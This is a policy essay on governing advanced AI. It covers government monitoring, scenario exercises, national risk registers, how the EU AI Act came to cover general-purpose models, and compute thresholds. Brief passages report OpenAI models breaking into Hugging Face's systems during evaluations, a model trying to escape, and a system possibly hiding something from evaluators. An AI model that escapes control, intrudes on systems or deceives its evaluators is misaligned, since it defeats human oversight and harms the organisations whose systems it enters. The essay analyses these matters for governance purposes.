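Clause 7 contains a trigger, a measurable event that activates a duty fixed in advance. A drafter in 2021 might have thought such an event unlikely, but the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 would have met the condition. The clause requires ministers to say something about a breach but doesn't dictate their response, because some breaches come from a badly configured test and others from a model trying to escape, and these call for different measures.

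The provision still binds only the government. Parliament can question a minister who ignores it, but no court would enforce it. The institute could test only the models that companies agree to provide, because imposing a duty on companies would require a law.

### Monitoring AI progress

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), published in the same year as the strategy, is the most detailed early proposal for the kind of capacity the provision needs. Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments get information about AI too slowly because they rely on occasional meetings of experts, whereas they measure inflation and road traffic all the time. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a question, such as how well a system performs a task. Monitoring repeats the measurement so that officials can see change.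 If monitoring showed that attacks using AI were developing faster than defences, for example, a government could shift research money towards defence.

Whittlestone and Clark's main example concerns a present harm. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial computer vision systems from IBM, Microsoft and others performed unevenly for people of different genders and skin types. IBM responded by updating its system. The following year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to make such audits continuous instead of occasional.

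They also wanted governments to run the core of this work themselves, though universities and companies could do parts of it. In-house teams would work closely with policymakers, build technical skill in the public service and turn to new questions as AI changed. They predicted that without such teams, AI developments would repeatedly surprise officials, who would then write hurried and imprecise laws, while companies would fund measurement schemes that suited their own interests. They recommended starting with small pilot projects, such as a national record of harms from AI or a competition to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems.

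Experts disagree about how much warning monitoring can give. Whittlestone and Clark argued that some progress is predictable, citing scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and computation. The UK government was more cautious in its 2023 paper. It noted that performance on existing tasks had improved predictably, but that researchers had also reported new abilities that smaller models lacked. Some experts thought these abilities were less new than they seemed. If they do appear suddenly, extrapolating from past progress will not predict them.

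The larger limitation is that Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal explicitly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal work. They expected governments to test products that any customer could buy. Clark worked at Anthropic, which develops advanced models. Under their proposal, a government would have learned little about the Hugging Face breach until OpenAI disclosed it, because the models were running in internal evaluations. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, proposes that companies be required to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and that the law protect employees who reveal dangers.

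*The Closing Window* also says governments should have this knowledge in time to see when AI systems are close to automating AI research, because restraint would be harder to supervise after that. It acknowledges that the tools are immature, since benchmarks often miss important abilities and researchers have only begun to describe how particular threats would unfold. Compulsory reports would give officials more information, but not always enough to judge how dangerous a model is. This is a reason to fund better tests alongside the reports and to doubt any plan that relies on a single score.

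### Scenario exercises

Monitoring shows officials what is happening now, and scenario exercises help them find out whether a policy would still work if AI developed in an unexpected way. In 2023, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers on scientific evidence, built its first scenarios for 2030. Its staff identified five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and who would have access to it, and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. After staff removed the incoherent ones, 13 were left, and experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative.

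Each scenario ended with questions for policymakers. One question in "AI disappoints" was whether investors' loss of interest would also slow work on existing safety problems. In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", a company claimed to have built AGI, and evaluators couldn't tell whether the system was hiding something from them.

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), developed with the AI Security Institute, updates the set and adds labour displacement as a separate uncertainty. None of the scenarios assumes new action by the British government, so officials can add a policy to one and ask what it would change. The seven-clause provision above has a different weak point in each scenario.

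| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Weak point of the provision |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows and security measures contain most harms | With few alarming results, ministers may cut the budget |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but access is wide and many harms are hard to contain | There are too many models to test |
| Augmented Growth | AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and standards keep systems mostly secure | The tests may duplicate work done abroad |
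| Transformation Economy | AI is equally capable, but people supervise it much less and profits go overseas | The institute depends on foreign companies for access |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and misaligned systems pose severe risks | Six months between tests is too long |

The last weakness, the six-month interval between tests, is the easiest to fix. GO-Science cites estimates that leading models had roughly even odds of completing software tasks about four minutes long in March 2024 and 12 hours long by February 2026. At that pace, a model could be obsolete before the next round of tests. Clause 4 should therefore require tests for each major new model, and at least every six months.

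GO-Science deliberately gives no probabilities for its scenarios, so departments can't use them to determine how much to spend. The office itself reports that departments across government have used the scenarios to test policies, but a department that uses one in a workshop doesn't necessarily change a policy.

The American research institute RAND uses a different format that tests people's decisions more than their documents. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants face a sudden national security crisis that is also a sign of a much larger change in AI. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the group must recommend a course of action to the president. Such an exercise can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to act, which a written scenario may not reveal.

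### National risk assessments

Someone is usually responsible for a risk in a national register, but not for a scenario. *A policy professional's perspective on preventing TAI risks*, a set of notes from 2019 posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, explains how this worked in Britain. "TAI" means transformative AI, which could rapidly and radically change human welfare or power. The Cabinet Office collected risks with at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring within five years and assigned each to a department, whose minister then had to plan for it. The energy and business secretary, for example, had to plan for a release of radiation from a nuclear site.

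The notes recommended looking at least twenty years ahead, so that the register would include risks that are unlikely soon but worth preparing for now. The short horizon may have been the lesser obstacle, since anyone who gave a disaster from advanced AI even a 1 in 10,000 chance within five years would have placed it above the threshold of 1 in 20,000. The notes also cited disagreement among experts, and accepted that it might not have been sensible for the government to recognise the risk formally at that time. The government did list AI in its 2023 register, as a "chronic" risk, a category for continuing problems rather than sudden emergencies.

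The rest of the list borrows from British nuclear safety. It advises the government to recognise a risk, assign responsibility for it, fund research, record unexpected behaviour by AI systems, create an expert regulator, prepare for failures and help companies protect their systems. The notes are for readers already worried about catastrophic risks from AI, who could take the proposals to sympathetic officials. The author calls the notes unpolished and below the standard of policy research, so they are better as a source of ideas than as evidence.

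The author's comments from 2022 are perhaps more useful than the original list. The author no longer thought that governments had to recognise existential risk explicitly, and considered it more important that rules for today's problems should not get in the way if extreme risks became real. The author was also now wary of public research funding, because it might speed up AI capabilities as well as safety, and saw a system for recording incidents as useful but not essential. The breaches of 2026 strengthen the case for such a system, because one developer's account of a breach could warn the others before their own tests go wrong.

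### What makes principles actionable

Principles rarely come with a budget or someone responsible for carrying them out, so their drafters need other ways to get them into practice. In *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Stix (2021) proposed three conditions for doing this, drawn from the work of the EU's expert group on AI. Drafters should first assess the laws, institutions and interests already in place. They should involve people from different sectors and take their feedback. They should also provide mechanisms that help others apply the principles.

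The expert group's history shows that these conditions can conflict. The group drew on many sectors and consulted the public, but its passage on longer-term concerns became weaker in the process. Broad participation can make a text easier to accept, but it can also lead to the removal of parts that some participants dislike. The group did better on implementation when it turned its main principles into a list of questions organisations could use to check their own systems. Its call for regular assessments of longer-term concerns had no such tool.

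Stix's last condition is probably the most important for advanced AI. For example, the OECD principle that people should be able to override or decommission a harmful system becomes usable once developers have guidance to rehearse a shutdown before release, record how long it takes, and repeat the exercise after each major update.

### No-regret steps and the case for resilience

A government that doubts advanced AI will arrive soon can still begin with no-regret measures. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a RAND paper by Mazarr and Agachi (2025), compares six broad types of strategy for the United States and ends with several no-regret steps. They present these steps as first foundations for a comprehensive national strategy, which they think the country still lacks despite the Action Plan of July 2025. In their view, a plan for AI technology does not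 fully address the wider economic and geopolitical changes the technology could bring.

Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), makes an economic case for preparing for AI accidents. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some failures are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee every way in which small faults combine. Jackson expects AI agents to cause more such failures in power grids, communications and business networks, and so argues that a country should judge its AI policy by net benefit, meaning the benefits of AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and social disruption. On this reasoning, a country that adopts advanced AI later but loses less to accidents could overtake the country that adopted it first.

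The argument could persuade a finance or business ministry that has little interest in AI safety, because it presents resilience as part of competitiveness. But it rests on hypothetical futures, not measured losses. Jackson assumes that the benefits of advanced AI will be large, and he leaves out who gains and who loses within a country. And because resilience means the ability to recover, it offers less protection against the most severe forms of loss of control, from which recovery may be impossible.

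Many of Jackson's proposals would also be worthwhile against ordinary hackers and faulty software. Companies could limit how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour. Infrastructure operators could keep manual controls and the ability to find out quickly what caused a failure, and data centre operators could learn to isolate one misbehaving system without turning off everything else. These "no-regret" steps still cost money, as Jackson acknowledges for manual fallbacks. One of the cheaper steps is for local governments to check their legal powers in advance. Emergency services can clearly cut the power to a burning building, but it is much less clear that they may disconnect a data centre that seems to be the source of an AI agent disrupting the local water supply.

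## Why did the first draft of the EU AI Act leave out general-purpose models?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, less than a year after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write, translate and answer questions. The proposal defined AI broadly enough to include such a model but placed almost no duties on the company that made it. This gap came from how the Commission decided which systems were risky.

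### Duties that followed the intended purpose

The European Commission built its proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), on EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer states what a product is for and shows that it is safe for that use. The proposal prohibited some practices and set transparency rules for systems that interact with people, such as chatbots. Most of its duties applied only to "high-risk" systems. A system was high-risk if it was part of a product that safety law already covered, such as a medical device, or if its intended purpose was listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement.

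The "provider", usually the company that put a high-risk system on the market under its own name, had to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data and document how it worked. It also had to make human oversight possible and ensure that the system was accurate, robust and secure. Basing these duties on use made sense because the same technique can sort holiday photographs or asylum applications, and only the second use justifies duties this demanding.

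The design worked less well for a model without a single purpose. Suppose a developer trains a language model and sells access to anyone who wants it, and a small software company builds the model into a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool is high-risk because recruitment is on the list, but the model is not, because its developer never intended it for hiring. As the tool's provider, the software company is responsible for the quality of the training data, although it has never seen most of that data and cannot retrain the model. If the model ranks women lower because of patterns in its training data, the software company has a legal duty to fix the fault but little power to do so.

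The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, traced this problem to the product safety approach. It argued that AI is a system that passes through many hands and affects people differently in each context, rather than a product or a one-off service. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared trying to fit general-purpose systems into the Act to putting a square peg in a round hole.

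### The first warnings and the first exemption

Researchers pointed out the gap within four months. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) described a case much like the hiring tool, in which a company adapts a general language model to make decisions in law or healthcare. They said it was unclear whether the original developer or the adapting company had to meet the requirements, and warned that this could create loopholes. They urged the Commission to address the problem "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market". They also noted that a digital assistant giving medical or financial advice did not seem to fit any of the eight areas.

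The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, sent a submission the same month. In *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, Brakel (2021) predicted that future systems would be even more general than GPT-3, and proposed that providers assess all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses instead of classifying it by a few stated purposes. This would have closed the gap, but nobody can list every use of a general model, so regulators would still have had to decide how much assessment was enough.

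The next official text took the opposite approach. National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, whose presidency changes every six months. Slovenia held it in late 2021, collected written comments on the proposal from 18 governments, and on 29 November issued a compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The text added an article on "general purpose AI systems", which it described as able to perform generally applicable functions such as speech recognition, question answering and translation.

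The new article exempted the developers of general-purpose systems. Selling or releasing such a system, open source or not, would not by itself bring it under the regulation, because, according to an explanatory recital, it should not count as having an intended purpose. Anyone who used one for a regulated purpose, or built it into a regulated system, would become the provider. In the hiring example, the software company would therefore bear all the duties of a provider. Under the recital, the model's developer should also cooperate "as appropriate" with its customers and the authorities, but recitals guide how a law is interpreted and do not create duties on their own.

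The presidency had thus answered the question Clarke and colleagues raised, though probably not as they had hoped. It had also given critics a specific article to amend.

### Duties for developers before ChatGPT

The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published in March, addressed general-purpose systems first. The institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), published in May, contained complete draft articles. Its definition repeated the Slovenian list of functions almost word for word and added that such a system can have "multiple intended and unintended purposes". But the articles would have reversed the exemption by requiring developers to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and its other high-risk requirements as far as possible. Developers would also have had to assess foreseeable misuse,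 look regularly for new risks, give safety information to customers and register their systems. An outside body would have checked each system before release.

The institute supported these articles with an economic argument from ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI. ALLAI argued that if all the duties fell on the companies that use general-purpose systems, small firms might find compliance too expensive or even technically impossible. They could then lose access to the best systems, and Europe would fall behind. The argument challenged the common view that exempting developers would help innovation, because an exemption helps the developer by shifting the duties to its customers.

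The main objection to including general-purpose models was that developers can't know what customers will do with them. ALLAI (2023) replied that product safety law already has a concept for this, "reasonably foreseeable use", and that companies whose systems may have a large impact can be expected to think about likely uses. The reply is convincing for hiring, which is an obvious use of a model that reads text. It is weaker for abilities that surprise the developer, such as GPT-3 unexpectedly learning to write simple computer programs, an example the Future of Life Institute itself mentioned.

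By September 2022 the Council had moved far from the Slovenian exemption. The software industry association BSA complained in a letter that the new Czech presidency's text would make all general-purpose AI comply with most of the Act's requirements before release, regardless of its risk or use. BSA argued that this contradicted the Act's focus on well-defined high-risk uses. In October, ten civil society organisations argued for duties on developers. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) reports that they wanted developers and users to share responsibility according to their control, resources and capabilities.

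National ambassadors approved the Council's position in mid-November, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers formally adopted the position on 6 December. Hendrix (2023), in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, quotes the Council as explaining that the new language dealt with general-purpose technology that "gets integrated into another system which may become high-risk".

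The position required developers to meet the high-risk requirements if customers might use their general-purpose systems for high-risk purposes. But it left two large gaps. First, the duties would begin only after the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose AI in a later measure. Second, a developer could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no strong reason to expect misuse. The developer in the hiring example might have avoided the duties just by forbidding high-risk uses.

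### Parliament, the three governments and the final two tiers

The European Parliament was still working on its position when ChatGPT became popular. In April 2023, researchers including Timnit Gebru, who is known mainly for work on present harms, published a policy brief on general-purpose AI. They argued that the Act should cover it throughout its life cycle and should not exempt the original developers, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*. Another 57 people and institutions signed the brief.

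In the position it adopted in June 2023, Parliament used the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Unlike the Council, it gave every developer of such a model duties that did not depend on how customers might use it. Bas, Salinas and colleagues (2024), in *The EU AI Act*, examined a May draft of this position and considered the duties generally adequate but too vague. Each was about one sentence long, and evaluation by independent experts was only an example of how a developer could show that its model was safe. They worried that such wording could turn the duties into mere recommendations. They also found hardly any duties for the period after a model's release.

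Parliament's text included one requirement that bears directly on loss of control. Developers had to achieve an appropriate level of "corrigibility", meaning that people can correct the model. The text did not define how to measure it.

Parliament's text also treated ordinary foundation models much like the most capable ones. Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, proposed a separate category for "high-impact" foundation models, whose complexity, capabilities and performance would be well above average. The Commission would set the thresholds.

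France, Germany and Italy opposed a two-tier approach in November 2023. *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025) quotes their joint paper, in which they insisted that the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such". They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Industry groups, again including BSA, objected on similar grounds. France and Germany also had commercial reasons for caution, since Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were building models that the new duties would cover. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) had already argued in July that investment in computing power, data and talent would matter more to Europe's success in AI than regulation.

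Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. It has one tier of duties for all general-purpose models and a stricter tier for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The table compares these tiers with Parliament's position.

| Subject | Parliament, all foundation models | Final Act, all general-purpose models | Final Act, added for systemic risk |
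|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and information for customers | Required | Required | Further details about evaluations |
| Training data | Checks on data quality; for generative models, a summary of copyrighted material | A public summary of the training content and a copyright policy | Nothing further |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Required for foreseeable risks | Not required | Required |
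| Model evaluation | One suggested method | Not required | Required, with adversarial testing |
| Cybersecurity | An appropriate level | Not required | Required |
| Serious incidents | No specific duty for developers | Not required | Developers must report them |
| Registration | A public EU database | Not required | Developers must notify the Commission |

The compromise imposes lighter duties than Parliament's version on most models and stricter duties on a few. Developers of open-source models have only the duties on copyright and the training summary, unless their model poses systemic risk. The three governments failed to prevent binding duties, but codes still have a role, since developers can use an approved code of practice to show that they comply. The word "corrigibility" no longer appears in the duties, but the final recitals still mention problems in controlling models and aligning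 them with human intent as a possible systemic risk.

The software company in the hiring example is still the provider of a high-risk tool. But the model's developer now has to explain the model's capabilities and limits to the company, so that the company can meet its own duties. The developer's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, while 2026 amendments postponed the duties for the hiring tool until December 2027. The rules for general-purpose models therefore began to apply before many of the high-risk rules that the Commission had designed the Act around.

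### Did technology neutrality make the Act more durable?

The three governments had appealed to technology neutrality, the principle that rules should not depend on a particular technique. A standard example is emissions trading, which puts a price on carbon and lets companies choose how to cut their emissions. The EU adopted the principle for telecommunications in 2002, and its telecoms rules have largely kept up with changes in the networks. The Commission also described its AI proposal as future-proof and said it had made the definition of AI as technology-neutral as possible.

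Ojanen tested this claim by comparing nine documents that mention technology neutrality or future-proofing, including the draft and final Acts, the three governments' paper, and statements from industry and civil society. Neutrality helped in one respect, by giving the Act a definition of AI that covers more than machine learning, so new kinds of system can come under it without an amendment. Industry and the Council had wanted a narrower definition for legal certainty.

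But Ojanen concludes that the Act would have been "severely outdated" without specific rules for general-purpose models, even though these rules partly depart from technology neutrality. A large AI model can have abilities far beyond its intended purpose, unlike a telecommunications network, whose purpose is clear. Ojanen therefore thinks drafters should ask whether a neutral rule widens or narrows the law's reach as technology changes.

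Neutral rules also have a democratic drawback. They are general, so the details must be worked out later, and the Act leaves much of this to standards organisations dominated by industry. Ojanen warns that value judgements about acceptable risk could then be presented as technical choices. More specific laws need more frequent revision, but each revision gives a parliament another chance to debate them.

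This analysis relies on documents rather than experience because the main duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply when it was written. Ojanen acknowledges that the Act's durability is only potential and depends on enforcement. Measuring durability by a law's reach also risks some circularity. A law may cover a new kind of system and still impose duties that make little sense for it.

The dispute also combines two ideas that drafters can separate, technology neutrality and the principle that duties should depend on use. The final Act gave up the second, but its definition of a general-purpose model is still technology-neutral in the sense that it does not require any particular technique. The computation threshold is less neutral, because it measures how developers built a model instead of what the model can do.

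### Did advocacy or timing produce the repair?

One explanation for the later addition of general-purpose models is that early advocates had prepared wording that lawmakers could use once they became interested. Another is that the advocacy succeeded only because the EU had not yet adopted the Act when ChatGPT appeared. On this view, the same submissions would have achieved little if the EU had finished a year earlier.

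Accounts of the final Act tend to attribute its coverage of general-purpose models to ChatGPT and similar products. Ojanen writes that the models became a key test for the law after these products spread in late 2022. An introductory note to the final text, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, also links the models' inclusion to the rapid spread of generative AI.

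This can't be the whole explanation, because governments had already decided before ChatGPT existed that developers should have some duties. National ambassadors had approved the Council's version by then, and BSA was complaining about duties for general-purpose AI in September 2022. The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU Can Take On General Purpose AI* described the question as "hotly debated", and its examples were GPT-3 and several image generators, not ChatGPT.

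It is harder to show that advocates supplied the wording. The first official definition appeared in a text that exempted developers, and the Future of Life Institute copied it from there. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act* records that the institute published an open letter and commented on the Commission's plans before the 2021 proposal, but the proposal still left out general-purpose models. Some of the institute's later ideas resemble parts of the final Act, including those on information for customers, misuse and cybersecurity, but the Act does not include its proposal for compulsory checks by an outside body. The institute also reported that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had suggested a version of its recommendation to include general-purpose systems by default. This shows that the idea had reached Parliament by May 2022, but not where Voss got it.

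The timing of ChatGPT's release explains the strength of the duties on general-purpose models better than their existence. Before ChatGPT, the Council was willing to postpone the details and let developers exclude high-risk uses. Duties that applied regardless of use, and a separate tier for the most capable models, entered the official positions only in 2023. If the EU had adopted the Act at the end of 2022, the duties would probably have been closer to the Council's weaker version. Early advocacy may have helped make the developer's responsibility an open question, while ChatGPT made weak duties harder to defend.

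Internal records of the negotiations could distinguish between the two explanations. The most useful would be the comments that 18 governments sent to the Slovenian presidency in October 2021 and the drafts that led to the Czech text. The advocacy explanation would be much stronger if governments repeated arguments or phrases from the August submissions, and weaker if they raised the issue independently or because companies had asked for an exemption. Interviews with Parliament's negotiators could show whether they had drafted duties for foundation models before 30 November 2022, and whose proposals they used.

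Canada is an imperfect comparison. Its government introduced an AI bill in June 2022 that, like the EU proposal, had no specific duties for general-purpose systems. In late 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the responsible minister proposed adding them, but the bill lapsed in January 2025. This suggests that a popular product can be enough to prompt a government to fill such a gap while its bill is unfinished. However, Canadian officials could by then read the European drafts, so advocates in Brussels may have influenced them indirectly. A better test would be to see how long legislators took to amend an AI law that their country had passed shortly before ChatGPT's release despite similar warnings.

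## How can a law define the future systems it covers?

The final EU AI Act covers a hiring tool because of what people use it for, but it covers the most capable models mainly because of how much computation went into training them. Other legislators have used a model's capabilities in tests, its developer's size, or an official's decision to designate it. Developers need to know early enough to comply whether a law applies to them, which favours simple measures fixed in advance. But any such measure is also a guess about which future systems will be dangerous, and a simple one can quickly become outdated.

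### A new name for the same systems

Renaming AI does not change a law's scope. In September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump had offered his social media followers two names, and "super intelligence" received 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

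For now, "super intelligence" means what "artificial intelligence" already means in a federal statute. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) gives the definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A spam filter fits that definition, so it counts as super intelligence. According to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), the executive order changes no statute, puts no obligations on private parties and sets no penalties.

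The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new statutory definition and to assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing one. Several federal laws on AI research and standards may rely on the current wording, so a broader or narrower definition could change what they cover.

The deadline fell on 28 November 2026. No proposed definition appears to have become public by the start of December, but the order doesn't require publication, and Kratsios may have sent the president a text privately. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates publicly traded companies, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face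 a free speech challenge. Only Congress can change the statute. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, so any new statutory definition will need Democratic votes from January.

In the same month as the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which uses almost the same word for something very different. The bill applies it to systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A court could tell the two meanings apart because each text has its own definition, but this would be harder for someone who reads in the news that an agency has bought "super intelligence".

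### Scope by use

South Korea's AI Basic Act, like the EU's high-risk rules, attaches duties to listed uses. It covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. Use-based rules still cover the uses they list when the technology changes. For example, a duty to check lending decisions for discrimination applies to any kind of model that makes them, including kinds not yet invented.

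Defining the covered systems by a list of sensitive uses fails when a system has no listed use. General-purpose models posed this problem in the first draft of the EU AI Act. More recently, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Such a list would probably not have covered them, because they were not screening job or loan applications.

### Scope by training compute

A compute threshold applies a rule to every model whose training took more than a set number of operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Developers can estimate this number before they start. For most language models it is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) multiplied by the number of tokens (the fragments of text that the model learns from). The model needs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how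 each parameter should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had nearly these dimensions, and Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it. Which laws apply to such a model depends on the threshold each government has set.

| Text | Compute line | Status | Does 3.6 × 10^25 exceed it? |
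|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 | In use | Yes |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 | In force | Yes |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | No |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, set by decree | In force | No |
| US House bill to ban artificial superintelligence | 10^25, adjusted yearly | Pending | Yes |

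Compute thresholds can have different legal effects. The EU's lowest threshold is a rule of thumb. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that a model above 10^23 operations generally counts as general-purpose if it can also generate text, audio, images or video. Crossing the EU's threshold for systemic risk creates a presumption that the developer can contest. In SB 53, 10^26 operations is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a developer below it has no duties under the law and a developer above it has no exception to claim. The Korean decree adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people.

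The American order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required developers to report on their training and safety tests. It set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Its drafters evidently thought that a given amount of computation could be more dangerous in biology than in general text.

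No known model had reached 10^26 operations when the order appeared, but such gaps close quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has estimated that the computation used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. The developer of the example model would need 2.8 times as much computation to reach 10^26 operations, which would take about eight months at fivefold yearly growth. At the same rate, going from the European threshold to the American one, which is ten times higher, would take about 17 months.

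At the same time, developers find ways to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations would need about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later, and a model with that capability would fall below the Californian and Korean thresholds. After a little more than two years, the capability would need less than 10^25 operations, and the EU's presumption would not cover the model either.

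Growth in computation and gains in efficiency therefore cause opposite errors. As computation grows, a fixed threshold covers more models, including some that are no longer remarkable. It also misses models with the capabilities that worried its drafters, because efficiency gains let those models fall below it. Raising the threshold exempts the unremarkable models but also more of the efficient ones. Lowering it covers more of both, so periodically changing the number cannot by itself correct both errors.

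DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gave an early example of the efficiency problem in December 2024. Its V3 model had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion of them for any one token. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta had used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek still reported that V3 did better on most tests than the Llama model, which Meta had released five months earlier.

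### What training compute misses

Training compute thresholds work as long as compute is a good guide to what a model can do. Developers have found several other ways to make models more capable, which has weakened the connection between compute and capability.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, such as writing a program that passes its tests. SB 53 counts the computation this uses, and the EU counts the computation used by methods that developers apply to improve a model before release. But a small amount of extra computation can greatly change what a model can do. Suppose the example model generates a trillion tokens of trial answers and then trains on all of them. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to generate and six to train on, so this adds 3.2 × 10^24 operations, or about 9 percent. The extra training might turn a model that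 can describe software flaws into one that can find and exploit them.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI has not published either total. Epoch attributed the difference to OpenAI getting better returns from the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, on a smaller model. If the estimate is right, a compute threshold set between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the more capable GPT-5. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again, which would make GPT-5 an exception.

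None of these thresholds counts the computation used to run a model after training. A model can use that computation to try many approaches to a problem, check them and choose the best. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of visual puzzles, reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved about 76 percent of them. With 172 times as much computation, it solved about 88 percent. The law would treat the model the same way in both cases because its training total is the same, even though a user with a larger budget could get better results from it.

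Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, creates a different problem. If the example model generates a trillion tokens of answers and a 30-billion-parameter model trains on them, the two steps together take about 10^24 operations. This is a tenth of the EU's threshold, although training the larger model took 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The small model will usually be weaker overall, but it may come close to the large one on a narrow task, including a dangerous one. The EU counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, but its recital on the subject does not mention the computation used to train the model that generated the data.

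The most basic assumption behind thresholds is that training ends before use begins. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, considers models that go on learning from the people who use them. When he wrote, no company had released a general-purpose model that could keep learning as people do, though the coding company Cursor was already updating one of its models several times a day. A model that keeps learning could acquire a dangerous ability after release, or lose a safeguard its developer had installed. Neither the compute total nor a pre-release audit would reveal the change. Each user's copy might also develop differently, so regulators could eventually have at least as many models to regulate as there are users.

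The EU's rule for companies that modify someone else's model is aimed at large changes. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company becomes responsible as a provider if it significantly changes the model. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute.

For the example model, a third of the original total is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the company can't know or estimate that total, and the model poses systemic risk, the guidelines use a third of 10^25 instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Before it becomes a provider, a company that knows the total can therefore do almost four times as much retraining as one that doesn't. Learning from a single user's everyday use would almost certainly stay far below both figures.

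### The case for thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism but still think the thresholds are useful. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that governments should use them as a first filter to decide which models deserve closer examination, but that compute alone should not determine what precautions a developer must take. A developer knows the approximate total before training starts, when it can still plan safety tests, and a regulator can partly check the figure against records of chips and cloud services. Because computation is expensive, a threshold also leaves out universities and small companies without a separate exemption.

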